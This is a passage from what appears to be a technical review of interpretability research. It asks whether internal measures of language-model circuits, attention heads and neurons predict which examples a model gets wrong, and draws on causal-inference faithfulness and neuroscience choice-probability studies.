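If *f* equals 0 when *x* = *u* and equals *u* when *x* is set to zero, the output is *u* in both cases. Ablating *x* therefore doesn't change the output, even though the whole output comes from *x* in the intact system.

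In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 logits to the correct next token and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. They found that repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. It sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution, so that removing the head improved the prediction. Repair this uneven is more likely to weaken a per-example correlation than to eliminate it.

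A backup can be even harder to detect than the component it replaces. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to the name-copying task (this is a different Gong from the first author of the letter-memory study). Removing the Name Movers together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. They also proved that a completely dormant backup can have the same activity, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as an irrelevant component. A per-example correlation uses only the activity, so it can't distinguish the two. To find the backups, they measured how much the effect of ablating each head grew once the Name Movers were gone. This separated the known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.94 (computed over heads instead of examples), compared with 0.67 for the best score taken from the intact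 model.

All these experiments remove something, whereas a per-example correlation depends on the natural variation of an intact model. Whether compensation also occurs there is therefore the important point for interpreting a null. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide the most direct evidence. They studied four models judging whether a statement was true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then weakened that signal by degrees and measured the contribution of components further on:

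contribution = own part + *γ* × dose

At a dose of 1, the signal has its normal value; at 0, it carries no information about whether the statement is true; and at −1, it has the value for the matching statement with the opposite answer. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope *γ* reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Components with a negative slope often push against the verdict in the intact model and push less as the signal weakens. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at half doses with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent emergency response to ablation is a connection that is always active.

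If so, compensation also reduces per-example correlations. Suppose a head's contribution has a standard deviation of 1 logit, and everything else that affects the margin has an independent standard deviation of 2. The head's correlation with the margin is 1/√5, or 0.45. If later components offset 70% of every change in the head, only 30% of each change reaches the margin, and the correlation falls to 0.15. The 70% comes from the ablation experiments and is used here only as an illustration. Ahmad and colleagues tested only pairs of statements that the models judged correctly, so their results don't show whether compensation works equally well on errors, the cases that matter most here. If some errors occur because compensation fails, the backup's activity might predict them better than the head's would.

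### The assumption that causes do not cancel

A researcher who infers from a missing correlation that there is no causal connection has to assume that effects don't cancel each other out. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines named this assumption the Faithfulness Condition. It is unrelated to the faithfulness of a circuit, which is how well the circuit preserves the model's behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* entry, the condition requires every statistical independence among the variables to follow from the causal structure, not from effects whose strengths happen to balance.

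The standard example is the contraceptive pill. The pill directly raises the risk of thrombosis, but it also lowers that risk by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a risk factor. If the two effects cancelled exactly, pill use and thrombosis would be statistically independent even though the pill affects thrombosis.

In the four-example case, the cancellation is visible in the head's covariance with the margin, which is a sum of three terms:

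variance of head + covariance with backup − covariance with distractor = 1.25 − 1.25 − 0 = 0

The first term is the head's own effect, and the backup's opposite pattern cancels it. But zero correlation does not imply independence. The two correct answers occur when the head adds 0 or 3 logits, and the two errors occur when it adds 1 or 2, so a plot of accuracy against the measure would still show a pattern.

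People usually defend the assumption by arguing that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that, in linear systems, the combinations of effect strengths that cancel exactly have measure zero, so strengths drawn at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of cancelling exactly.

But not every system gets its effect strengths at random. Andersen (2013) argues in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* that evolved systems often survive because their effects balance. Some sea slugs, for example, live in estuaries where the saltiness of the water changes with the tides. The salt affects their cells in several ways, but two ion pumps together keep the balance of ions in their muscle cells steady. Over the slugs' normal range, the saltiness outside is therefore statistically independent of the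 ion balance inside, even though it affects that balance. The philosopher Weinberger describes a similar reply from Cartwright and Hoover, that cancellation becomes likely when a policymaker is trying to bring it about.

A trained network seems more like the slug and the policymaker than like a random draw. Training adjusts all the components together to make the right answer likely, but it doesn't require any one component's contribution to stay visible in the output. This is an argument by analogy, but the negative slopes that Ahmad and colleagues measured are the kind of balancing we would expect from it.

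Cancellation can be approximate, and it can happen along a single path. *When Dependence Disappears* points out that an effect whose direction depends on the state of the system can average out in pooled data without any fine tuning. In its toy example, predators and the growth of their prey are linked in opposite ways in two phases of an ecological cycle, so they look unrelated over the whole cycle. Something similar could happen in GPT-2 small, where McDougall and colleagues found a head that suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. Such a head would hurt when the model was about to give the right answer and help when it was about to give a wrong one. Its activity might have almost no correlation with correctness over all the examples, even though it affected the answer in every one.

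The Encyclopedia treats faithfulness as a methodological principle rather than part of what causation means. When two variables are independent, researchers should prefer an explanation that implies their independence over one that makes it a coincidence. The same approach seems right for a null correlation, which makes the hypothesis that a head is irrelevant more attractive but doesn't establish it. Interpretability researchers need to assume faithfulness less than most scientists do, because they know every connection in the network and can intervene on any of them.

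### Correlation without causation in the brain

Neuroscientists have had the opposite problem for decades, with a nearly identical measure. In *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* (Britten, Newsome and colleagues, 1996), four monkeys watched moving dots and reported with an eye movement which of two opposite directions the dots were going in. When most of the dots moved at random, the task was hard enough that a monkey's choice varied across repeated showings of the same stimulus. Britten and colleagues recorded 299 neurons in MT, a brain area that responds to motion. Each neuron fired most for one direction.

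For each neuron, they calculated an AUC for how well its firing rate predicted whether the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction. This choice took the place of a correct answer, and they called the AUC the choice probability. The average was about 0.55, and neurons fired about 7% more when the monkey chose their preferred direction. Only about a quarter of the neurons had individually significant choice probabilities, but 84% of those were above 0.5.

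The design avoids the problem of difficulty described above because it compares trials whose stimuli have the same direction and strength. A researcher can't repeat trials this way with a language model, because the model produces essentially the same activations every time it processes the same prompt. The closest equivalent is a group of different prompts matched on everything that makes them hard.

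Britten and colleagues took the result as evidence that these neurons each have a small influence on the choice. Later researchers have questioned this inference for two reasons. First, neurons share much of their variability. If neuron A drives the choice and correlates with it at 0.4, and neuron B has no influence on the choice but correlates with A at 0.5, then B could still correlate with the choice at 0.2. Second, the signal might travel from the decision back to the sensory neurons.

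Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, separated these two kinds of activity in monkeys judging their own movement. Neurons in two areas appeared to respond to the movement in similar ways, but their responses mainly reflected sensory input in one area and the choice in the other. Timing can help to distinguish activity that contributes to a decision from feedback. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* found that the relation with choice appeared early and stayed steady in one visual area, which fits a contribution to the decision, while its timing in another area suggested feedback. The two can also operate together, and the model of Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*,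 includes both.

Within a single pass through a transformer, later layers can't influence earlier ones. But when a model writes an answer token by token, each new token becomes input for the next step. An internal measure taken partway through the answer may therefore correlate with correctness because the tokens already written have determined the answer. Even within one pass, many heads read the same residual stream, so a head with no influence on the answer can correlate with correctness much like a head with a lot of influence.

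*A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* treats a choice probability as only circumstantial evidence that a neuron is involved. It suggests finding a neuron with one, activating it, and seeing whether the animal's choices change. There is good evidence that such interventions can work on groups of neurons. *Defining the V5/MT neuronal pool for perceptual decisions* cites experiments in which electrically stimulating small groups predictably changed decisions about what an animal saw. In 2017, Panzeri and colleagues proposed combining recordings, behaviour and intervention. The three complement each other because a recording shows what information the neurons carry, its relation to behaviour shows whether that information goes with the choice, and an intervention shows whether changing the neurons changes the choice.

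### What a good null rules out

A well-supported null result shows that variation in the measure, over the range observed, does not account for which examples fail. The result is well supported only if it holds among examples of similar difficulty and a plot shows no curve that a correlation would miss. It then counts against the explanation that the mechanism was too weak on the errors, and gives the researcher reason to look for a competing component or for later layers that lose the signal. It also means that the measure alone is of little use as a warning that the model is about to fail.

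The internal measure's range matters because a missing correlation is only informative about values that occurred. If a head always added between 2 and 3 logits, a missing correlation with correctness would not show what would happen if it added none. Correctness has to vary too. Pandey found that one model, Qwen3-8B, agreed with the user's false belief on every test prompt, so no internal measure could have correlated with its correctness.

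Pandey also reports a null result and interprets it carefully. The study's main claim is that the same heads detect false statements whether a model is judging a claim or deciding whether to agree with a user. A simple account of the MLP layers' role is that they affect agreement only by changing what these heads write. To test this in Qwen2.5-72B, Pandey ablated 16 MLP layers one at a time on 100 prompts. Pandey measured how much each ablation changed the heads' output along the direction associated with sycophancy, and how much it changed the model's preference for agreeing over disagreeing. If this account were right, ablations that changed the heads' output more should also have changed the preference more.

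The change in the heads' output did not correlate with the change in the preference. The rank correlation was −0.21 (*p* = 0.43), and the ordinary correlation calculated from the published values is about 0.02. But 14 of the 16 layers changed the heads' output. Some late layers changed it only slightly yet had a large effect on the preference, which suggests that they affect the model's output by another route. Pandey therefore takes the missing correlation as evidence against the simple account, but not against the shared set of heads.

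That restraint is justified, but the correlation is across layers rather than individual examples. Each of its 16 data points is a layer, with effects averaged over the prompts. With so few points, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.64 to 0.32, so even a fairly strong correlation across layers remains possible. More data of the same kind would still not show whether the heads' signal was weaker on the prompts where the model agreed with the false belief. To test that, a researcher would have to record the heads' output on each prompt and compare those prompts with the rest.

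Pandey does make a comparison of that kind, using the residual stream instead of the heads. The analysis converts the residual stream at each layer directly into logits, as if the network ended there, and compares trials where the model resisted the user with trials where it gave in. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two groups peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 of 26 and narrowed to 8.9 by the end. Pandey interprets the peak as a sign that the model works out the correct answer and later layers override it. But a gap in the middle layers shows only that the failed trials already differed from the successful ones at that point. The model could have favoured the right answer in both groups, but less strongly in the failures, or favoured it only in the successes. Distinguishing these possibilities would require the values for the failed trials alone, because a difference between two averages doesn't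 show which answer the model favoured in either group.

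## Studies in which the internal measure tracks correctness

Several studies have measured a mechanism and found that the measure differs between right and wrong answers. The most thorough is the arithmetic study by de Varda and colleagues, which covers 13 models and uses interventions to check its correlations.

### Sums in digits and sums in words

De Varda and colleagues asked whether models fail on arithmetic problems written in words when the neurons that handle problems written in digits play little part in the answer. They tested 13 models from six families, with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits, English words, Spanish words and Italian words. The median model got 87.4% right in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

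The digit circuit is the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest average attribution scores on the digit sums. A worded sum's loading is the total of these neurons' scores on that sum. A loading of 0.6 means that, to a linear approximation, the circuit accounts for 60% of the model's preference for its answer to the original sum over its answer to the altered sum, which swaps plus and minus.

Correct answers had higher loadings than errors in every combination of model and language with at least 30 correct answers.

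| Language | Median accuracy | Models with a significant positive *r* | Range of *r* | Median *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4% | 12 of 13 | 0.11 to 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 11 of 13 | 0.06 to 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 9 of 13 | 0.19 to 0.50 | 0.29 |

The ranges and medians seem to cover only the significant correlations. With about 2,000 sums, a correlation misses significance only if it is smaller than about 0.05, and none of the ranges goes that low. The typical value across all 13 models is therefore probably a little lower than the table shows.

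For a normally distributed measure, the highest possible correlation is about 0.78 at the English accuracy of 36.4% and 0.52 at the Italian accuracy of 6.8%. The median correlation is roughly half of this limit in both languages, so its decline from English to Italian doesn't mean that the circuit matters less in Italian.

When the loading was low, the models almost never answered correctly. Accuracy rose with the loading, but so did the uncertainty about whether a given answer would be right. De Varda and colleagues conclude that the loading predicts failure more confidently than success. We would expect this from the formula margin = *g* × *u* − *c*. A weak signal *u* is enough to cause an error, but a model can still answer incorrectly when the signal is strong if later layers carry too little of it to the output (low *g*) or the push towards a wrong answer is large (high *c*).

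But low accuracy alone would produce some of this asymmetry. In Italian, predicting that the median model gets every sum wrong would be right 93% of the time. A right-or-wrong outcome is also most uncertain at 50% accuracy, so uncertainty has to rise as accuracy climbs from near zero towards one half, whatever the cause. The English results are better evidence that the circuit is necessary, because accuracy is near zero at low loading, far below the overall 36%. A stronger test would use a format in which the models get most sums right. If they need the circuit, accuracy should still collapse when the loading is low.

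### Confidence, difficulty and patching

Since the loading comes from the model's preference between its own answers, it might just be an indirect measure of confidence. De Varda and colleagues scaled it in a way that removes the simplest form of this problem. If the model prefers its answer by 8 units of log-probability on one sum and by 2 on another, and the digit circuit supplies half of the preference each time, the loading is 0.5 in both cases, so a strong preference doesn't automatically raise it.

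They ran their regression with confidence measures and probes as controls on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and divided the explained variance among the five predictors. The loading remained significant in all three languages. In English it accounted for 11.0% of the variance in correctness, nearly as much as the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities (11.9%). Entropy accounted for much more than the loading in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%). Entropy is therefore the better choice for only predicting errors, and it also takes less computation. The loading is useful because it adds information that entropy misses and connects the errors to particular neurons.

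The loading matched or exceeded both probes, but the probes were trained to predict correctness on digit sums, where their AUCs were 0.93 and 0.92. The circuit also came from digit sums, so this fairly compares how well the two methods transfer to worded sums. It doesn't show how well a probe trained on worded sums would do.

The study did not control for the difficulty of the sum. The problems ranged from two-term sums of two-digit numbers to three-term sums of three-digit numbers, and half required a carry. If long sums are harder and also have lower loadings, some of the correlation comes from length. Controlling for entropy may remove part of this effect, but comparing sums with the same number of terms, digits and carries would be better.

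In the patching check, de Varda and colleagues used an intervention instead of the linear approximation in all 13 models. While a model read the altered sum, they overwrote the neurons of the digit circuit with their values from the original sum, then measured the fraction of the model's original preference that returned. This fraction correlated positively with correctness in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and significantly in 32. The correlations were much larger than those for random sets of neurons.

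The experiment shows that the circuit has more influence over the model's choice on sums the model gets right. De Varda and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the circuit drives accuracy. But when the model gets a sum wrong, the patch restores the model's preference for its wrong answer, so the result doesn't show that more activity in the circuit would have corrected the errors.

In another check, De Varda and colleagues used sets of sums on which the model was 80% accurate in every format. They built one digit circuit from 1,600 sums the model got right and another from 400 it got wrong. Loading on the circuit from correct answers correlated with correctness at 0.38 in English, 0.30 in Spanish and 0.38 in Italian. For the circuit from wrong answers, the correlations were −0.05, 0.11 and 0.10. This suggests the correlation depends on neurons that help produce correct answers, although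 the circuit from wrong answers is also noisier because it comes from a quarter as many sums.

In these balanced sets, the circuit from any format also predicted correctness in every other format, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53. The digit circuit therefore stands out only because digits are the format in which the models already get most sums right. A likely explanation is that all four formats use the same arithmetic neurons to different degrees. De Varda and colleagues also compared whole models, which is a different level of analysis.

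### Attention to the relevant part of the input

In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) studied factual questions, such as what year a particular basketball player was born. They called the player's name a constraint because the answer has to fit it. In three sizes of Llama-2, they measured how much information attention carried from the constraint words to the position where the answer began. The models were wrong more often when attention carried less information.

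Yuksekgonul and colleagues then trained a probe to predict errors from the attention weights that every head in every layer gave to the constraint words. Across ten datasets with more than 40,000 prompts, the probe did about as well as the model's confidence in its answer, and often slightly worse. Combining the two gave the best predictions in most cases. In the two smaller models, they could usually predict a failure early enough to save half of the computing time.

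The attention weights also predicted how well known the player was, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65. The models do better on famous players, so weak attention may be a sign that the model knows little about a player rather than the cause of its wrong answer. The probe predicted errors better than popularity alone, but popularity was measured roughly, by the number of site links on the player's Wikidata page. Because the probe combines the weights of every head, its success doesn't identify a specific mechanism. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that attention doesn't explain all the failures, since the models sometimes attended to the constraint and still answered wrongly.

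More recently, Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) found a similar relation in models that process images. In *Mind's Eye*, they gave the models multiple-choice puzzles that involve rotating shapes, folding paper and finding patterns. People averaged about 80%, while the best models scored below 50%. On 200 of the puzzles, the researchers measured how much attention fell on the correct option while the model wrote out its reasoning. The amount of attention correlated with correctness at *r* = 0.34, which rose to 0.41 after they corrected for the attention that models tend to give to uninformative parts of an image.

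When the model was right, the correct option received more attention than the wrong options (0.24 against 0.16). When it was wrong, there was almost no difference (0.18 against 0.17). Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models find the relevant information but can't reason about it reliably. The near-equal attention in the failures doesn't fit that conclusion well, and looks more like a mechanism that was too weak. The quarter of puzzles with the most attention on the correct option supports their conclusion better, because accuracy there was still well below human performance.

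The correlation may also be inflated because some puzzles have four options and others six. Six options spread attention more thinly and make a lucky guess less likely, so attention and correctness could be correlated even if neither affected the other. The comparison between options in the same puzzle avoids this problem.

When the model answered incorrectly, Sinha and colleagues found no significant difference in attention between the option it chose and the correct one (*p* = 0.31). This is some evidence against another possible explanation, that the model chose an option early in its reasoning and then attended to it because it had chosen it. If so, attention should have favoured the chosen option on errors too. However, with only about 110 errors, they could have missed a modest preference.

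### Support for the right answer

In an earlier study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly a mechanism in Llama-3-8B supported the right answer to arithmetic problems. They found that the model solves these problems with a "bag of heuristics". Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a subtraction whose result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raise the logits of answers that fit it. The right answer usually gets the highest logit because many of these small contributions add up.

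Nikankin and colleagues tested two possible reasons why a model gets some sums wrong. Too few neurons might be relevant to the sum, or the relevant neurons might contribute too little to the right answer's logit. They compared 50 sums the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The sums it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, so a shortage of neurons could not explain the errors. But the neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly higher on the sums it got right, and the researchers concluded that too small a contribution was the main cause of failure.

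This is limited evidence for that conclusion. With 50 sums in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.56 standard deviations, and the observed one was slight. The contribution is also part of the right answer's logit, so some relation with correctness follows from how the model adds up its output. The comparison also leaves out support for wrong answers. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 may promote about thirty different numbers, so the heuristics could also cause errors by promoting a wrong number too strongly. Such interference might explain why the errors had more relevant neurons.

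A later study, *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), found a much larger difference in two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The task required the models to retrieve two numbers and add them, with filler dots in the prompt. The study converted the residual stream into scores for number tokens. The sum was among the top two numbers 10 to 16 times as often when the model was right as when it was wrong. Since the sum is the answer, some difference of this kind is almost inevitable. The result for the two original numbers is more informative. They appeared in 55% of DeepSeek V3's errors and 34% of its correct answers, and in 82% of Kimi K2's errors and 72% of its correct answers. When the models were wrong, they had usually retrieved the numbers but had not added them.

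In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied why a model can answer a question in one prompt but not in another, using tasks outside arithmetic. They identified attention heads whose output describes the task, such as "opposite" when the task is to give an antonym. More of these heads were active, and their activity was stronger, on prompts the model answered correctly than on prompts it got wrong.

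A weak signal and interference can occur together. Yang and colleagues gave the model lists that paired products with their makers, and some lists also included a missile paired with its country. This ambiguous example reduced activity in the heads for the intended task and increased it in the heads for naming a product's country. A researcher who measured only the first set of heads would have found a weak mechanism and missed the competing one.

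### Predicting errors from the geometry of features

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, predicted a model's errors on examples without running the model on them. A model can represent a concept as a direction in its residual stream. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap, and Lu and colleagues expected the model to have trouble combining concepts whose directions are close. For each concept in a combination, they added up the absolute cosines of the angles between its direction and the others, then divided by the number of concepts. The highest result is the combination's interference score, which is zero when all the directions are at right angles.

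The first tests of the score used small transformers trained to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Most models failed more often on commands with higher scores, so the score correlated negatively with correctness. The table shows the models with a 12-dimensional residual stream. The limit in the table is the highest correlation with correctness that a normally distributed measure could have at the given accuracy.

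| Share of commands used in training | Accuracy | *r* | Limit on the size of *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 70.3% | −0.283 | 0.76 |
| 8% | 96.3% | −0.160 | 0.43 |
| 16% | 99.0% | −0.112 | 0.27 |
| 32% | 99.5% | −0.049 | 0.21 |
| 64% | 99.5% | 0.030 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 99.6% | 0.051 | 0.19 |

The correlation weakens as accuracy approaches 100%, but the limit falls too. In the first three rows, the correlation is 37% to 42% of the limit, so the interference score may be just as closely related to failure at 99% accuracy as at 70%. Above 99%, the relation weakens and then changes sign. These last models make only about four or five errors per thousand commands, and Lu and colleagues leave them out of their main conclusions. Models of other sizes show a less regular pattern. At about 98% accuracy, the correlation was −0.045 in one model and −0.139 in another.

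The researchers also checked simpler explanations for the correlation between the interference score and correctness. The correlation generally held among commands with the same number of concepts, though it was weaker for the shortest ones. In 11 of 13 models, the interference score correlated more strongly with correctness than did the frequency or co-occurrence of the concepts in the training data.

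In another check, they trained models on identical data with different random starting points and kept 75 of them. If the score reflected only the training data, another model's scores would predict a model's errors as well as its own scores do. When they ranked all 75 sets of scores from worst to best at predicting a model's errors, the model's own set had an average rank of 42, compared with 38 expected by chance (*p* = 0.008). So the geometry of the individual model matters, but the effect is small, and most of what the score predicts seems to be common to models trained on the same data.

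The same method worked for Llama-3.2-3B on two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. Lu and colleagues used only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately, so missing knowledge could not explain the errors. The correlation between interference and correctness was −0.210. When they grouped questions with similar scores into bins and averaged each bin, the correlation was stronger than −0.85. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual questions, so the stronger correlation is not a better result.

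The sign of the correlation also depended on how the researchers processed the data. Different types of question formed clusters in the residual stream, and these clusters differed in typical interference score and in accuracy. Higher interference went with more errors within clusters, but when the researchers pooled the raw scores, the correlation between interference and correctness was +0.178. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Subtracting each cluster's average from its representations restored the negative correlation. The correction is reasonable because the relation also appears within clusters, but the researchers identified the clusters by looking at plots, and another choice of clusters might have given a different value.

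### The need for a control circuit

Even a robust correlation may not be specific to the measured circuit. If a model's components are generally less effective on hard examples, many circuits will correlate with correctness, including those for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks, using ablation instead of correlation. They found circuits for six tasks, including addition, name copying and science questions, in five models. They then compared how much accuracy on a task fell when they ablated its own circuit versus the other tasks' circuits.

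For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a second method of finding circuits. These circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. If such a circuit is less active on errors, this may mean only that general-purpose parts of the network are less active.

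Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points. This makes specificity less of a concern for the circuit in de Varda and colleagues' study, which is also made of neurons. But neuron-level circuits varied much more from one example to the next. The neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of any single example's circuit. A low loading on a fixed set of neurons could therefore mean that the model solved the sum with different ones. This can't have happened often in the arithmetic study, because the models almost never solved sums with low loadings.

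A researcher can test whether the correlation is specific to a circuit by computing the same correlation for a control circuit. Random neurons are a weak control, since most of them have little effect on any answer. A circuit of the same size from an unrelated task is a stricter control, because its neurons affect the model's output but should have no particular connection to the failures being studied. The researcher can measure both circuits on the same examples and bootstrap the difference between their correlations. De Varda and colleagues come closest to this test with the circuit they built from wrong answers to digit sums, but that circuit also comes from arithmetic, so it can't show whether a circuit for an unrelated task would have predicted the errors equally well.

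## Studies in which the mechanism looks intact on failed examples

Other researchers have examined the examples a model gets wrong and found that, by their measure, the mechanism worked much as it does on other examples. If they are right, the mechanism was not too weak on those examples, so either a competing signal outweighed its output or later layers lost it. The strength of this conclusion depends on what they measured and whether they compared individual examples or only averages.

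### Attention on missed matches

Gong tested 15 language models on the letter-memory task, which psychologists call the N-back task. They came from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families and had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. The model has to compare the current letter with the target, which is the letter N positions back. Each sequence of 24 letters contained four lures, letters that repeat the current one at the wrong distance. The prompt always showed the correct answers to earlier letters, so one mistake could not cause the next.

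The study scores performance with a measure from psychology called sensitivity:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

A hit is a match that the model reports, a false alarm is a non-match that it calls a match, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A model that can't tell matches from non-matches has a *d*′ of 0. The median model scored 2.57 when the target was one letter back and 0.91 when it was four back. Lures caused most of the false alarms. When the target was two back, the models called a median of 79% of the lures that were one position off matches, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

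Misses, the matches that a model fails to report, provide the cleanest test of the two accounts. If misses occur because attention spreads to the neighbouring letters, the heads should be off target on misses, giving a neighbouring line more attention than the target's line. They were off target on only 16%, 7% and 8% of misses at two, three and four back, compared with about 9% to 12% of correctly reported matches. The per-example correlation between being off target and missing is therefore roughly 0.07 at two back and slightly negative at three and four back, so this measure of attention is almost useless for predicting which matches the typical model will miss.

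Gong then trained a classifier on correct trials to read the answer from the heads' output, and applied it to the failed trials. In 41% to 57% of failures, the heads attended to the right place, but the classifier already read the wrong answer from their output. In 27% to 43%, it read the right answer, which was then lost in later layers.

The figures for misses are medians over 14 models at two and three back and over 12 models at four back. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, is an exception, with heads off target on 68% of misses at two back and 51% at three back. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was 45% at three back. If the 14B model's heads were on target for most of its hits, as in the other models, attention would predict its misses quite well. But the measured heads also contribute less to performance in that model. Replacing the outputs of its ten most important heads with their averages lowered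 *d*′ by 0.17 to 0.48, compared with a median of 0.93 across all the models. Other heads must contribute much of the 14B model's performance, and the measure doesn't include where they attend.

### Lures that attract attention

False alarms to lures seem to support the opposite conclusion. In 91% to 96% of them, a neighbouring line, usually the lure's, received more attention than the target.

Gong still rejects the attention account because these heads appear to attend by content, to wherever the current letter occurred before. On a lure trial that place is the lure, so a head that works as usual will attend to it. Attention is on target for only about 25% of correctly answered non-matches, so off-target attention on a non-match is normal and does not by itself produce an error. On this view, the model errs by treating the repeated letter as a match without accounting for how far back it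 was.

That explanation requires the model to have information about the distance. To check, Gong trained probes on the residual stream to tell matches from lures. The model's preference for "match" separated the two with a median AUC of 0.63 at two back and 0.58 at three back. The probe's AUC at the best of nine depths was 1.00 and 0.98. The probe also correctly classified 95% and 86% of the lures that the models had wrongly accepted as matches.

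The last two percentages mean little without the AUC. They cover only lures that the model wrongly accepted, so a probe that called everything a lure would score 100%. The AUC rules this out, because a high AUC requires the probe to rank matches above lures. The result is weaker in the GPT-2 family, where the probe's AUC at three back was 0.84 to 0.89 and the probe recognised only 53% to 69% of the wrongly accepted lures.

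A more direct test would compare the model's attention on accepted lures with its attention on rejected lures. The 25% figure doesn't allow this comparison because it combines rejected lures with letters that resemble nothing nearby. If attention went to the lure equally often in both groups, that would be strong evidence that attention doesn't determine which lures the model accepts.

### Sharpening attention and removing distractors

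The two accounts also predict different fixes. Gong sharpened the attention of the top three heads by dividing their scores by 0.67 before converting them into weights, which concentrates the weight on the highest-scoring positions. This raised *d*′ by a median of 0.05, while flattening the same heads' attention lowered it by 0.32.

The other repair weakened distracting content. Gong found the 19 dimensions of the residual stream that encode which letter is present, and halved that part of the signal for every earlier letter except the target. Sensitivity (*d*′) rose in 42 of 43 combinations of model and distance, by a median of 0.60. In Qwen2.5-14B at three back, it rose from 1.60 to 3.38. Removing 19 random dimensions had almost no effect (−0.03), and removing the target's letter instead lowered *d*′ by 1.54.

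A simple model of the decision explains why one repair could do so much more than the other. If a fraction *α* of the distractors' content is gone, then

*d*′ = (*S* + (1 − *α*) × *B*) / √((1 − *α*)² × *D* + *Z*)

Here *S* is how far the target's signal separates matches from non-matches, *B* is the shift caused by distractors (negative when lures push non-matches towards "match"), *D* is the variance that distractors add, and *Z* is all other variance. With *S* = 2, *B* = −0.5 and *D* = *Z* = 1, sensitivity is 1.06. Removing half of the distractors' content raises it to 1.57. Sharpening a head affects only the distractor content that this head passes on. If the head already puts 90% of its attention on the target's line, that content comes from the remaining 10%, while other heads continue to add theirs. The model is incomplete because it predicts the largest gain from removing all the distractor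 content, but full removal gave a smaller gain (0.46) than removing half.

These experiments favour interference, but less strongly than the difference between 0.05 and 0.60 suggests. Blurring the neighbouring letters should also help if attention spills onto them, because the spilled attention would then pick up less of the wrong letter. The repair also requires knowing which letter is the target, so it gives the model information it may have failed to compute. Since the heads attend by content, blurring a lure's letter at every layer may also stop them from attending to the lure. Measuring attention again after the repair would show whether this happened.

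Sharpening is also a limited test because it strengthens whichever position already leads. On most lure errors the lure leads, so sharpening could not have corrected them even if misplaced attention had caused them. Its failure is more informative about misses. Removing distractors mainly reduced false alarms, from a median of 23% to 9%, while the hit rate rose only from 81% to 83%. That split depends partly on the decision threshold, which Gong reset after each intervention. Even so, the case for interference would be stronger if the best evidence that attention was correct, which concerns misses, came from the same errors as the best evidence that removing distractors helps, which concerns false alarms.

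Attention does limit performance in very small models. Gong trained 300 transformers with one attention layer and no residual stream, and their average *d*′ fell from 2.67 at one back to 2.15 at six back. Such a model outputs a weighted average of letter vectors, and a fixed weighted average can't reveal whether two letters are equal. If each letter has a score *s* and a pair's score is the sum of its letters' scores, then "aa" scores above "ab" only if *s*(a) > *s*(b), and "bb" scores above "ab" only if *s*(b) > *s*(a). Both can't be true, so the model can only detect a match by attending differently when the letters match.

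Even in these models, sensitivity was unrelated to how strongly attention favoured the correct distance over its neighbours (rank correlation −0.05), and sharpening attention made the models worse. Attention is the bottleneck, but blurred positions do not seem to be the reason. A second layer removes the bottleneck, because the first layer can copy the target's letter to the current position and the second can compare it with the current letter. With two layers, a residual stream and learned position codes, *d*′ was between 6.4 and 7.2 at every distance.

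### Errors from which a probe can read the right answer

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, measured how often the right answer remains readable when a model gives a wrong one. Each prompt paired eight names with eight tasks, added 64 random tokens as a distraction, and asked for the task paired with one of the names. The pairings were new in every prompt, so the models could not answer from facts learned in training. They tested 16 models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters.

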